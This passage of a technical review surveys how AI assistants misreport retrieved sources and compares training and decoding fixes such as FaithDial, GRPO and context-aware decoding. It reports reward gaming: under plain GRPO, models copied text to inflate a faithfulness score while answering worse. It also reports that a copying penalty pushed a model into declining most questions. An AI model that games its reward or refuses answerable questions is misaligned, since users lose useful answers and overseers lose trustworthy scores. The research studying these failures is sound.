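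The researchers graded the answers by hand and found that together the tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. The tools rarely declined to answer, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. Some tools made up links or cited copies of an article on other sites. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies didn't guarantee correct citations.

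These very high rates measure how well a tool identifies the source of a text, not how well it reports the contents. The excerpt was already in the query, so a tool could name the wrong newspaper without changing any facts in the story. Some of the publishers also blocked the companies' web crawlers. In those cases a tool may have had no access to the original, and the best response would have been that it couldn't find the article.

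In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from the four assistants the BBC had tested earlier. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

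The 20% is therefore more relevant to altered facts than the 45%, but it is still too broad, because it includes answers that are inaccurate only because they correctly repeat an outdated source. The 31% and the 20% also overlap, since one answer can have both problems.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August 2026 that several models gave misinformation when asked about false claims that were already circulating, including some about AI-generated images, wars and royal fallings-out. This happened both before and after Full Fact had published its own articles on the claims. Before a correction exists, an assistant that searches the web may find only the false claim and repeat it faithfully. Once there is a correction, a false answer means that the search missed it, the assistant relied on another source, or the generator misreported what it read. The analysis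 deliberately used misleading material, so it can't show how often assistants go wrong on ordinary questions.

### A wrong "first"

A well-known error from February 2023 shows how a superlative can change when the source is freely available. In an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard, a user asked what discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. NASA had announced one of them in September 2022. Here are the two versions:

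| Text | Claim | Comparison set |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's announcement | "For the first time, astronomers have used NASA's James Webb Space Telescope" to image a planet outside the solar system directly. | Images taken with Webb |
| Bard's reply | Webb took "the very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system". | Images taken with any telescope |

Bard's version is false, because astronomers using the Very Large Telescope in Chile photographed such a planet in 2004, before Webb's launch in 2021. Both versions include the telescope, the planet and the word "first", but NASA's sentence is about the first picture of such a planet taken with Webb, whereas Bard's is about the first taken with any telescope.

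The comparison set became wider, as in the false claim that Ireland is second in Europe. This change is easy to make because the comparison set is only implied in NASA's sentence. A person in a hurry could make the same mistake.

Google didn't show what text, if any, Bard had as input when it wrote the reply, so we can't tell how the error arose. Bard may have retrieved a page based on the announcement and misreported it, or it may have combined partly memorized news stories. Bard was also much weaker than current assistants, so this example illustrates the error but doesn't show how common it is now.

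### Conversations with chatbots

A company or public service may use a much smaller model than the leading assistants do. In *HalluDetect*, Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025) tested five versions of a chatbot that advises consumers in India on complaints and legal disputes. All five used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and retrieved four passages from a collection of legal documents for each reply. A second language model played the customer in 30 conversations with each version.

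An automatic detector then looked for hallucinations and rated their severity from 1 to 5. Only those rated 4 or 5 counted, which excluded polite offers of help and other harmless additions. The table gives the results.

| Version | How it works | Hallucinations per turn | Conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Rewrites the question, retrieves passages and replies | 0.82 | 60% |
| Stricter prompt | Also has instructions to stay within the passages | 0.77 | 63% |
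| Editor | Revises its first reply | 0.45 | 57% |
| Fact checker | Checks each claim in its first reply | 0.59 | 50% |
| Agents | Divides the work among roles such as paralegal and lawyer | 0.42 | 47% |

The share of conversations affected ranges only from 14 to 19 out of 30, a difference that could easily be chance. The detector's accuracy is a bigger problem, because when people reviewed its output on another set of conversations, only about 55% of its warnings were right, though it found at least 80% of the real hallucinations. If it was equally accurate here, the basic chatbot's true rate was closer to 0.5 per turn than 0.82.

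Many of these hallucinations would be unsupported additions. In one reply, the chatbot gave two phone numbers for a state consumer commission, neither of which was in the retrieved passages. They may have been correct, but a consumer couldn't have known that from the reply. The detector can also wrongly flag information that comes from the conversation itself. It flagged an email address in a draft letter because the legal documents didn't contain it, although the user had supplied the address earlier.

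Detectors designed for single replies did even worse on these conversations. About 72% of the warnings from HHEM 2.1, a version of the detector behind Vectara's leaderboard, were false alarms, often because it flagged questions and suggestions. The leaderboard's rates therefore can't be assumed to hold for chat, though this doesn't discredit the leaderboard itself, which applies a commercial version of the detector to summaries.

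Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations between people and assistants with 1,856 in which a language model played the user. The tasks were planning a trip, a meal, a gift or a course of learning. Hallucinations were significantly more common in the conversations with people, both per reply and per conversation.

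Wang and colleagues suggest that people asked for more specific things, such as a weather forecast or the web address of a course, and so exposed the limits of what the assistants knew. This is plausible, but the two sets of conversations differed in several other ways:

| | Human users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Who flagged hallucinations | The users themselves | Outside annotators |
| Assistants | GPT models, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek V3 | GPT models only |
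| Average length of the assistant's turns | 1,308 tokens | 496 tokens |

The difference in length could matter a great deal, because a reply more than two and a half times as long has more room for errors even if each sentence is equally reliable. People who took part in a conversation may also notice different errors from people who read it later. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of having a human user.

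This study doesn't measure how often assistants misreport sources either, because they had no set documents to report. A made-up web address counts as a hallucination, but there is no passage for it to contradict.

The figures in *HalluDetect* don't show the same pattern. In 115 conversations with legal experts, the basic chatbot had 4.04 detected hallucinations per conversation, or about 0.55 per turn, compared with 0.82 per turn with simulated customers. However, annotators had worked on the experts' conversations, and if they removed false alarms from the count, that alone could explain the difference.

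### Why the rates differ so much

The choice of questions has a large effect on the measured error rate. FACTS Grounding avoids requests that need logical or mathematical reasoning, while FACTS Search has many questions that need several steps. Full Fact picked topics on which false claims were spreading. None of these sets is a random sample of what people ask, so an assistant's error rate in everyday use could be lower than in any of the tests, or higher if its users mostly ask about recent events.

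Benchmarks and audits also differ in how they score replies based on inaccurate sources. A reply that faithfully repeats a mistake in its document passes FACTS Grounding, but a journalist auditing the reply who knows the story would mark it inaccurate.

The evaluations also use different graders. Vectara can apply one detector to thousands of summaries from every model, so its comparisons are consistent, although the detector's faults affect all of them. The European broadcasters used journalists in many countries, who could recognize a subtle distortion of a local story but may have disagreed about what made a problem "significant".

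Products also change more often than audits appear. The benchmarks usually test a named model through a programming interface, with a fixed prompt and, in FACTS Search, a fixed search engine. A consumer product adds its own search index and hidden instructions, and the company can change either without renaming the product. The Tow Center's results for Grok 3 record how a beta version behaved in early 2025, but comparing them with a later benchmark score can't show that the underlying model has improved.

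None of this work gives a rate for altered superlatives. FACTS Grounding records whether a reply failed, but its published scores don't separate failures by type. Vectara gives one score for a whole summary. The broadcasters' accuracy category groups a wrong rank with a wrong date and an outdated fact. To calculate a rate, researchers would also need to know how many replies took a superlative or rank from their source, and none of these studies counted them.

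Even a large audit might contain too few errors about ranks, records or "firsts" to estimate how often assistants make them. If one answer in ten includes such a claim from a source, and an assistant alters one in 200 of these claims, then 300 of 3,000 answers would include one and only one or two would get it wrong. A useful estimate would need thousands of passages chosen because they contain such a claim, with graders who check that claim in each reply.

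## Remedies that change the training

A generator learns from the replies it imitates and the rewards it receives, so researchers have tried changing both. The methods from 2021 to 2023 label, rewrite or add to the conversations in Wizard of Wikipedia. Most newer ones have a model write several answers and then train it towards the faithful ones. But a model can also avoid unsupported statements by copying its snippet or saying very little, and some of the methods encouraged this.

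### Labelling the faithful replies

Rashkin and colleagues ran an entailment classifier over the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia and found that only 23% followed from their snippets. Instead of discarding the rest, they gave every training reply three labels, called control codes:

- whether it contains a first-person singular pronoun, such as "I"
- whether its word precision, the share of its words that also appear in the snippet, is in the top, middle or bottom third
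- whether the classifier thinks the snippet entails it.

The codes c go in front of the snippet e and the conversation x. Training then makes the human reply y as probable as possible given all three, by minimizing

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x, e, c)

When the model replies to a user, the system always supplies the codes for no first person, high precision and entailment, to prompt the kind of reply that had those labels in training.

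Rashkin and colleagues also tried resampling, which draws up to ten replies and stops at the first one that passes all three tests. The table shows how T5 did on familiar topics. For each version, three people rated each of 100 replies from 1 to 5.

| Version of T5 | Predicted entailed | Faithfulness | Objectivity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 45.1% | 3.66 | 2.82 | 4.84 |
| Control codes | 89.0% | 4.64 | 4.53 | 4.66 |
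| Resampling | 74.7% | 4.14 | 3.82 | 4.77 |
| Both | 94.0% | 4.42 | 4.30 | 4.82 |

The rise from 45.1% to 89.0% is partly circular, because the classifier that supplied the labels also did the scoring. A model that had only learned what this classifier accepts would also score well. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and rely more on the human ratings, which confirm a large improvement. The circularity matters because the classifier and the human raters can disagree. Adding resampling to the control codes raised predicted entailment by five points, but people rated the replies as slightly less faithful.

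These codes made replies slightly less relevant, and Dziri and colleagues later found in their audit that a model using them often copied its snippet. A simpler method may work about as well. When T5 was trained only on the 12,000 or so replies that passed all three tests, about a sixth of the data, the classifier classed 91.9% of its replies as entailed. Nobody rated that version by hand, but the score suggests that much of the benefit comes from good replies to imitate. The codes do, however, let one model switch between styles.

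They do little to stop a reply from changing a rank. Rashkin and colleagues warn that a reply can drop the word "not" and still have high word precision. Dropping "second" has the same effect, so only the classifier could detect the error in the false Ireland reply.

In one of their examples, a user asks which countries have a version of *Dancing with the Stars*, and the snippet mentions only that the format comes from a British series, *Strictly Come Dancing*. T5 without control invented a superlative, replying that the British series "is the most popular". With the codes, the superlative disappeared, but the new answer, "british, uk, england, and japan", included Japan, which isn't in the snippet.

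### Rewriting the training replies

Dziri and colleagues created *FaithDial* by correcting existing conversations. Ten trained crowdworkers classified each of the wizard's replies in 5,649 Wizard of Wikipedia dialogues. They replaced unsupported content with facts from the snippet, added facts to empty replies like "That's nice", and reworked replies that ignored the user. If the snippet didn't answer the user's question, the wizard had to admit that in the new reply and offer something related. The workers couldn't copy passages from the snippet.

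Annotators rewrote 21,447 replies, or 84.7% of the wizard's turns. They also edited 28.1% of the user's messages because these no longer made sense after the changes. New annotators checked 500 edited replies and found 94.4% faithful, compared with 20.9% in the original conversations.

The team could now train the same model on faulty and corrected replies. Three people judged each of 200 replies per model, and scored the faithful ones for three other qualities on a scale from 1 to 4. (One published average is below 1, so the scores are safer to compare with each other than to read literally.)

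| Training replies | Model | Hallucinated | Cooperative | Engaging | Rewords the snippet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | T5 | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.72 | 1.95 |
| Original | T5 with control codes | 44.2% | 1.97 | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Corrected | T5 | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.33 | 2.43 |
| Corrected | T5 with control codes | 20.8% | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.42 |
| Corrected | T5 with contrastive training | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.60 | 2.92 |

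Correcting the training data cut T5's hallucinations by more than half and made its faithful replies more cooperative and engaging. The corrected set, *FaithDial*, is only about a third the size of the original, so extra data can't explain the gain. The test conversations also came from *FaithDial*, which might have favoured the models trained on it, but hallucinations also fell by about half on the original conversations, from 48.0% to 24.2%.

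This helps settle whether the errors come from the data or the models. Faulty training replies clearly cause many of them. But fewer than 6% of the corrected replies were unfaithful, and T5 trained on them still hallucinated about four times as often, so imitation can't explain all the errors.

Contrastive training, the last row in the table, shows the model wrong replies as well as right ones. The system turns the conversation and snippet into a vector c, the faithful reply into x⁺, and up to eight unfaithful replies into vectors of their own. It then minimizes

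L = −log [exp(c·x⁺) / Σ exp(c·x′)]

where x′ runs over all the replies, including the faithful one. The loss is small when the faithful reply matches its context much better than the others do. Some of the unfaithful replies were people's original ones. A model wrote the others from snippets in which the team had swapped entities or verbs. Dziri and colleagues report the improvement over plain T5 as statistically significant, but it amounts to about seven replies in 200.

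Automatic scoring found far fewer unfaithful replies than people did. A classifier that the team trained on *FaithDial* flagged 4.3% of plain T5's replies and 1.4% of the contrastive model's, while people found hallucinations in 23.2% and 19.9%, respectively.

The gains carried over only partly to other kinds of conversation. On Topical-Chat, 41.0% of replies from the *FaithDial* model contained hallucinations, compared with 71.4% for a T5 trained on Topical-Chat itself. On CMU-DoG, the rates were 48.4% and 68.4%. The *FaithDial* model was less cooperative on both datasets.

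One of the paper's sample replies suggests that even careful annotators can overlook a superlative. In the snippet, green was "commonly associated with merchants, bankers and the gentry" in the Middle Ages and Renaissance. A model trained on *FaithDial* replied that green was the colour "most related with merchants and bankers", which Dziri and colleagues label faithful. The change is slight, but a colour can be commonly associated with merchants without being the one most associated with them.

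### Building wrong alternatives word by word

Ordinary training only shows a model which word was right. Sun and colleagues designed MixCL, a training method that also penalizes specific wrong words.

MixCL first finds statements that are likely to confuse the model. Some come from a search of Wikipedia for passages that look relevant but aren't the right ones. The model generates others, and an entailment tool filters out those that match the correct knowledge. MixCL then replaces a phrase in the true statement with a phrase of the same type from a confusing one. For example, in a statement that the footballer Thierry Henry was born and raised in Paris, "Paris" might become "Montreal, Quebec, Canada". Some swaps exchange entities, such as people and dates, and others exchange grammatical units, such as noun phrases.

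The model reads the mixed statement one token at a time. If pⱼ is the probability it gives to token j, the loss is

l = −Σⱼ [φⱼ log pⱼ + (1 − φⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ)]

where φⱼ is 1 for an original token and 0 for a swapped one. A swapped token with a probability of 0.6 adds 0.92 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.11. Training therefore pushes down the wrong phrase without penalizing the true words around it. That makes the method a good match for errors of a single word, such as a changed rank.

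Three experts compared MixCL with ordinary BART on 100 conversations about familiar topics and 100 about new ones. MixCL raised the share of factual replies from 76% to 89% on familiar topics and from 82% to 87% on new ones, though the second gain could easily be chance. Its replies also scored higher for relevance and for sounding human. The choice of wrong statements mattered, since Knowledge F1 on familiar topics fell from 22.3 to 20.8 when they were random.

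However, MixCL doesn't receive a snippet when it replies, so the trial shows that the model recalled fewer falsehoods, not that it read a source more accurately. The same loss could train a model that does receive snippets, but Sun and colleagues didn't try this.

### Training on corrupted snippets

Retrieved text is sometimes wrong, and a model that has only ever seen good snippets may repeat whatever it receives. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fewer Hallucinations in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation via Augmentative and Contrastive Knowledge-Dialogue*, tried to prevent this with a method they call ACK-DEF. (The lead author is a different Sun from MixCL's.) They corrupted snippets to varying degrees and paired each with a suitably cautious reply. Three annotators then judged 400 test cases for hallucinations:

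| Snippet | Reply taught by ACK-DEF | Ordinary training | ACK-DEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The original | 13.0% | 14.0% |
| Synonyms for 10–20% of words | The original | 23.7% | 17.3% |
| Synonyms for 30–50% of words | The original, with hedges such as "If it is wrong, please tell me" | 33.7% | 24.3% |
| Antonyms | A stock reply, such as "I have no idea about that" | 21.7% | 5.7% |
| All | | 23.0% | 15.3% |

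ACK-DEF didn't help with clean snippets, and more than half of the overall improvement came from the antonym cases, where the model had learned to give stock replies with hardly any facts. When a snippet described golden retrievers as "unequal disadvantageously suited" to suburban life, the ACK-DEF model replied, "That sounds pretty good," while the ordinary model copied the error and replied that it owned a retriever "unequally suited" to the suburbs.

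Apart from the invented pet, the ordinary model's reply was faithful to a bad source. ACK-DEF tries to make replies factually correct by making the model rely less on its snippet, but that reliance is useful when the snippet is right. On new topics with clean snippets, the share of reply words that came from the snippet fell from 74% to 69%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model may have discounted correct information about unfamiliar subjects. This is possible, but the share also fell by about five points on familiar topics, and a model can use fewer of the snippet's words without discounting its information.

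The corrupted text was often nonsense. In the retriever example, "suburban or country environments" became "suburban surgery commonwealth environments", apparently because the synonym tool treated "or" as an abbreviation for "operating room". A model can learn to rely less on text like that without learning to do the same for a fluent sentence that gives Ireland the wrong rank.

### Preference training

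Many newer methods use direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same input x. One answer, y_w, is the preferred one, and the other, y_l, is the rejected one. *Stable-RAG* (2026), which applies DPO to answers based on retrieved passages, gives the loss as

L = −E[log σ(β log (π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)) − β log (π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)))]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a copy of it from before training, σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was before training and the rejected answer becomes less likely.

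In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train models to copy more from the passage they are given. For each question, they generated three ordinary answers and three that reused as much of the passage as possible, filtered them for faithfulness and fluency, and had a language model rank the rest. They used the best high-copying answer as the preferred one in training.

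Llama-3-8B reached 92.8% on FaithEval, a multiple-choice test in which the passages contradict common knowledge, after training on only 365 samples. Context-DPO, an earlier method, scored 80.2% after training on 18,000. The comparison isn't quite fair because 241 of the 365 samples came from FaithEval itself, although Long and colleagues removed them from the test. Context-DPO scored higher on ConFiQA, the benchmark that had supplied its training data. The new method's training also did more than encourage copying, since the preferred answers had the correct conclusion added and some rejected ones had a wrong conclusion.

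Scores for the same method can also differ widely between papers, so a small difference between methods tested in separate papers is weak evidence that one is better. For example, *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports only 37.5% for Context-DPO on FaithEval with the same size of Llama 3.

### Rewarding faithful answers

Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and rewards the better ones. In a widely used version called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer gets a reward R, and the system compares it with the group's mean μ and standard deviation s:

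A = (R − μ) / s

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. The difficulty is in choosing R.

Si and colleagues built 10,000 questions with known answers from facts in Wikidata, and GPT-4o wrote a passage for each. Some passages contained a deliberately false fact, so the model being trained could earn the reward only by following the text instead of its memory. The model wrote a full answer and then a short one, which earned a point if it matched the known answer. To score the full answer, the system showed it to the model in place of the passage and checked whether the model could still work out the short answer.

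This method, called CANOE, raised Llama-3-8B's average score on 11 tasks from 47.7% to 70.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 49.0% to 68.0%. Part of the gain came from learning the expected answer format, since Llama's average rose less, from 57.4% to 73.6%, when an answer only had to contain the right words. On three tasks with longer answers, the share of answers with no unsupported statements rose from 66.6% to 74.6%.

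Plain GRPO on the same questions taught the model to copy pieces of the passage, even when the task called for a full answer. GPT-4o's quality score for the model's longer answers fell from 64.3 before training to 23.5, whereas training with CANOE raised it to 79.7.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, explain why this happens. Suppose the reward is the share of sentences that a checker finds supported. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and s_c and s_a are the support rates for copied sentences and for those the model writes itself, then

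R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

Copied sentences are nearly always supported, so R rises with the share of copied sentences, ρ, even if the model gets no better at writing accurate sentences of its own. For example, if 98% of copied sentences (s_c) and 85% of the others (s_a) are supported, raising ρ from 40% to 80% raises R from 90% to 95%.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways and tested it on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers:

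| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words per answer | Declined | Correct answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2% |
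| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 55.7 | 1.7% | 41.8% |

Plain GRPO raised the reward almost to its maximum but made the answers much less useful. Penalizing copying led the model to decline most questions instead.

An alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives a sentence credit only if fewer than half of its words come from copied runs of five or more words, the passages support it, and the question alone does not. The method then compares each sentence with every other sentence the model wrote for that question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer.

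Among the sentences the models wrote themselves, the average unsupported share across five datasets fell from 4.7% to 2.9% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 17.9% to 10.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models also wrote more supported sentences of their own. Another language model did this scoring, but human annotators confirmed the decrease on one dataset, where Llama's rate fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. However, the method also made the models decline to answer less often, even when the passages didn't contain the answer.

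### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

A model can reach a correct answer through reasoning that misreports the source. In *GRACE* (2026), rewarding Qwen3-1.7B only for its answers improved the answers but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning from 67.7 to 63.6, as judged by a larger model. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both the answers and the faithfulness. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) makes the same point about search agents and rewards them for reasoning that follows from the evidence they find.

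The designs differ mainly in how they combine the two goals. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) rewards a correct medical answer only if the evidence supports the reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) cuts off the reasoning at the first unfaithful sentence and has the model continue from the faithful part. It finds such sentences with HHEM-2.1, the detector that mostly raised false alarms in conversations with the Indian consumer chatbot, so the method might need a different detector for dialogue.

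*FaithRL* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B averaged 84.3% correct answers and 9.8% hallucinations on questions that combine several facts. Its hallucination rate was 6.3 points lower than with plain GRPO and its share of correct answers was 3.6 points higher, which implies that it also declined to answer 2.7 points more often. These trials all concern questions or reasoning tasks, and none shows how a model behaves after several turns of conversation.

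### Must faithful replies sound less natural?

The trials suggest that the trade-off depends largely on what the training rewards. Control codes favour replies that share words with the snippet, and models with those codes became less cooperative on both the original and the corrected conversations. The *FaithDial* replies were both faithful and conversational, and a model that imitated them improved on both. Authored-Sentence Credit also caused no measurable loss of quality. Two language models rated the retrained model's answers about as good as the original model's. People who compared 75 pairs of answers preferred the retrained model's in 22 and the original's in 12, and the rest were ties.

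Copying still has an advantage when exact wording matters. Pham and colleagues analysed human labels and found that 1.9% of mostly copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of sentences that models had written themselves. For a ranking such as "second-largest island of the British Isles", a sensible compromise would be to copy the phrase and reword only the rest of the sentence. A model that paraphrases everything has more chances to lose "second" or "of the British Isles".

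### Has anyone trained on changed ranks?

None of these methods specifically trains a model to keep a rank or comparison set. *FaithDial*'s contrastive training creates wrong replies by swapping entities and verbs, and CANOE creates false passages by replacing one entity with another. ACK-DEF's antonym substitution might turn "largest" into "smallest", but the model then learns to give a vague reply rather than report the right rank. MixCL comes closest, because it could swap "second" for "third" if the confusing statement contained another ordinal, though it can't delete the word.

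Authored-Sentence Credit gives the false reply about Ireland no credit, because more than half of the reply is a single run of words from the snippet and the method counts it as copied. A correct reply that repeats the snippet also gets no credit, so training wouldn't teach the model to prefer the correct reply.

Preference training could target the error directly, with pairs of replies that differ only in the rank, such as "largest" and "second-largest". The dataset would also need snippets for which "largest" is correct. Otherwise a model could learn to favour "second-largest" regardless of the snippet.

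## Remedies applied while or after the reply is written

Developers who can't retrain a model can change how it writes a reply or check the reply before the user sees it. Some of these remedies need the model's word probabilities, which companies with closed models often don't reveal. Others need only the finished text.

### Writing out the fact first

A generator normally has to find the relevant fact and put it into conversational words at the same time. *Reason first, then respond* (Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues, 2021) divides these tasks between two models in a system called Knowledge to Response (K2R). The first model reads the conversation, searches Wikipedia and writes out the relevant fact. The second reads the conversation and that fact, then writes the reply. If a user asks about Ireland's size, the first model might write "Ireland is the second-largest island of the British Isles",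 and the second "It's the second-largest of the British Isles."

Expert annotators judged each system's replies to the same 100 turns from Wizard of Wikipedia, on topics that weren't in the training data:

| System | Hallucinated | Knowledgeable | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART without retrieval | 64% | 32% | 52% |
| RAG, in one step | 16% | 94% | 66% |
| K2R | 7% | 92% | 53% |

K2R hallucinated less than half as often as the one-step system, but its replies were less engaging. With 100 replies per system, both differences are close to what chance could produce.

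If the first step produces an error, such as "Ireland is the largest", the reply will almost certainly repeat it. Adolphs and colleagues replaced the first model's output in a chat about huskies with a made-up claim that companies like Starbucks use the dogs to deliver hot drinks in the Arctic. The second model replied, "Yes, they are used as delivery dogs by companies such as Starbucks."

They also trained a version whose trust in the fact can be adjusted. During training, they sometimes swapped the right fact for a random wrong one, and gave the second model a number from 0 to 10 for the chance that the fact was right. After training, raising this number from 0 to 10 increased the word overlap between the reply and the written-out fact from 37.9 to 66.8. But whoever sets the number doesn't know which facts are wrong, so a low setting also weakens the influence of correct facts.

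The second step can also lose a correct fact. When Adolphs and colleagues supplied the right short answers to a set of Google questions, only 75.5% of the replies contained them. They then had the model produce 30 candidate replies and took the first that contained the answer, which raised the share to 95.5%. A similar search for "second-largest" would catch a reply that left out "second". But it would also reject a faithful paraphrase such as "Only one island in that group is bigger", and it couldn't correct a mistake from the first step.

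### Boosting the words that the snippet makes likelier

Context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, runs the generator twice for every word, once with the snippet and once without. It then favours words that the snippet made more probable. If c is the snippet, x is the conversation and y is a possible next word, the new probability is

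p̃(y) ∝ p(y | c, x) × [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]^α

All the probabilities also depend on the words written so far. The number α sets the strength of the boost, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

Suppose a reply has reached "Ireland is the", and the snippet has raised the probability of "second" but not by enough. With invented probabilities, CAD changes them like this:

| Next word | Without the snippet | With the snippet | CAD, α = 0.5 | CAD, α = 1 |
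|---|---|---|---|---|
| second | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| largest | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

For α = 1, "second" gets a score of 0.45 × 0.45 / 0.10 = 2.03 and "largest" gets 0.55 × 0.55 / 0.90 = 0.34. Dividing each score by their total gives probabilities of 0.86 and 0.14. Ordinary greedy decoding would choose "largest", but with CAD it would choose the correct word, "second".

This works only if the snippet raises "second" by a larger factor than it raises "largest", which isn't guaranteed because the snippet contains both words. If many other words are possible and the snippet gives "largest" the bigger boost, CAD will make the error more likely. CAD also amplifies the influence of false snippets. If the model remembers the correct rank and the snippet has the wrong one, the same numbers apply with the words reversed, and "largest" rises to 0.86.

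Shi and colleagues tested CAD on questions whose passages had been altered to contain a false answer, which a faithful model should repeat. LLaMA with 30 billion parameters did so 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with CAD. An 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, which had been trained to follow instructions, improved much less, from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its score on unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

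Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, found the same trade-off in six newer models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their own method, factorized contrastive decoding (FCD), makes two separate comparisons. One replaces the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it, and the other replaces the passage with an unrelated one. The scores below are averages of accuracy and word-overlap F1:

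| Method | Passage contradicts memory | Ordinary passage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| AdaCAD, which boosts more when the two predictions differ more | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| FCD | 67.4 | 75.5 |

On ordinary passages, CAD got wrong 7.1% of the answers that sampling had got right, and FCD got wrong 3.7%. FCD takes more computation because it needs three predictions for each word. It could correct the Ireland error for the same reason as CAD, provided that swapping the passage or the instruction lowers the score of "second" more than that of "largest".

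*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports far greater damage from CAD. When the passages were correct, CAD reduced the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that exactly matched the reference from 31.6% to 14.8%. Part of the drop came from answers that were right but too long. Asked which country has the most pyramids, the model answered "Sudan" under a mild setting but copied a whole sentence about Sudan under a strong one. The difference from Lee and colleagues' results may be largely because the models in this test, unlike theirs, had no instruction training. *CoCoA* (2025) attributes CAD's losses to its fixed strength and adapts the strength to the degree of conflict, but CoCoA also did much worse than ordinary decoding in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

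Jiang and colleagues also tested false passages on questions that the models could answer correctly from memory. Ordinary decoding kept the right answer only 1% to 5% of the time, and CAD less than 1%. In one case, a misleading passage changed the answer for the largest ocean from the Pacific to the Atlantic. Their remedy compares the probability of the top word with and without the passage. If the probability is higher with the passage, the method increases the passage's influence. Otherwise, it shifts back towards the model's memory. This raised the share of right answers to between 16% and 33%.

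The same rule would make the Ireland error worse. In the table of invented probabilities, the top word has a probability of 0.90 without the snippet and 0.55 with it, so the method would favor the model's memory. Its formula would lower the probability of "second" from 0.45 to 0.39.

In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) also try to protect right answers from unhelpful passages. For example, a model correctly answered that the United States normalized relations with China in 1979, but changed the date to 1978 when given a passage that mentioned a major announcement that year. Their method ignores the passage when the model is already confident and the passage barely changes its prediction. If the model were confident in "largest" and the snippet barely weakened that confidence, the method would keep the error. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, it beat ordinary sampling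 by only about 0.2 points on average.

### Subtracting what the snippet alone would produce

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation*, also step in while the generator is choosing words, but they try to reduce the influence of irrelevant knowledge. Their method compares a prediction based on the knowledge k and the whole dialogue d with one based on the knowledge and only the user's last message q. For word i, it chooses the y with the highest value of

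p(y | k, d) − 0.3^(i−1) p(y | k, q)

The subtraction penalizes words that the model would produce from the knowledge without the rest of the conversation. Its weight falls from 1 for the first word to 0.3, 0.09 and 0.027 for the next three.

In a Chinese-language trial with a 10-billion-parameter model, the share of replies with false information fell from 39.0% to 17.3%, and the share of factual replies rose from 46.1% to 61.7%. The effect was smaller in chats with people, where the average hallucination score fell from 0.226 to 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1.

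This method could help if the search returned a passage about Ireland's population when the conversation was about area. It wouldn't correct a rank that the generator had miscopied from the right passage. In "Ireland is the second-largest", the rank begins at the fourth word, where the subtraction has almost no effect. Any effect there would be to penalise words that the snippet favours, including "second".

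### Choosing the most certain reply

Another remedy generates several complete replies and keeps one. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, tested two ways of choosing. The first measures how probable the generator found its own words. For a reply s with N tokens, the score is the average log-probability:

(1/N) Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

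The second measures agreement. An entailment classifier estimates the probability that each pair of replies support each other, and a reply's score is the sum over all the candidates:

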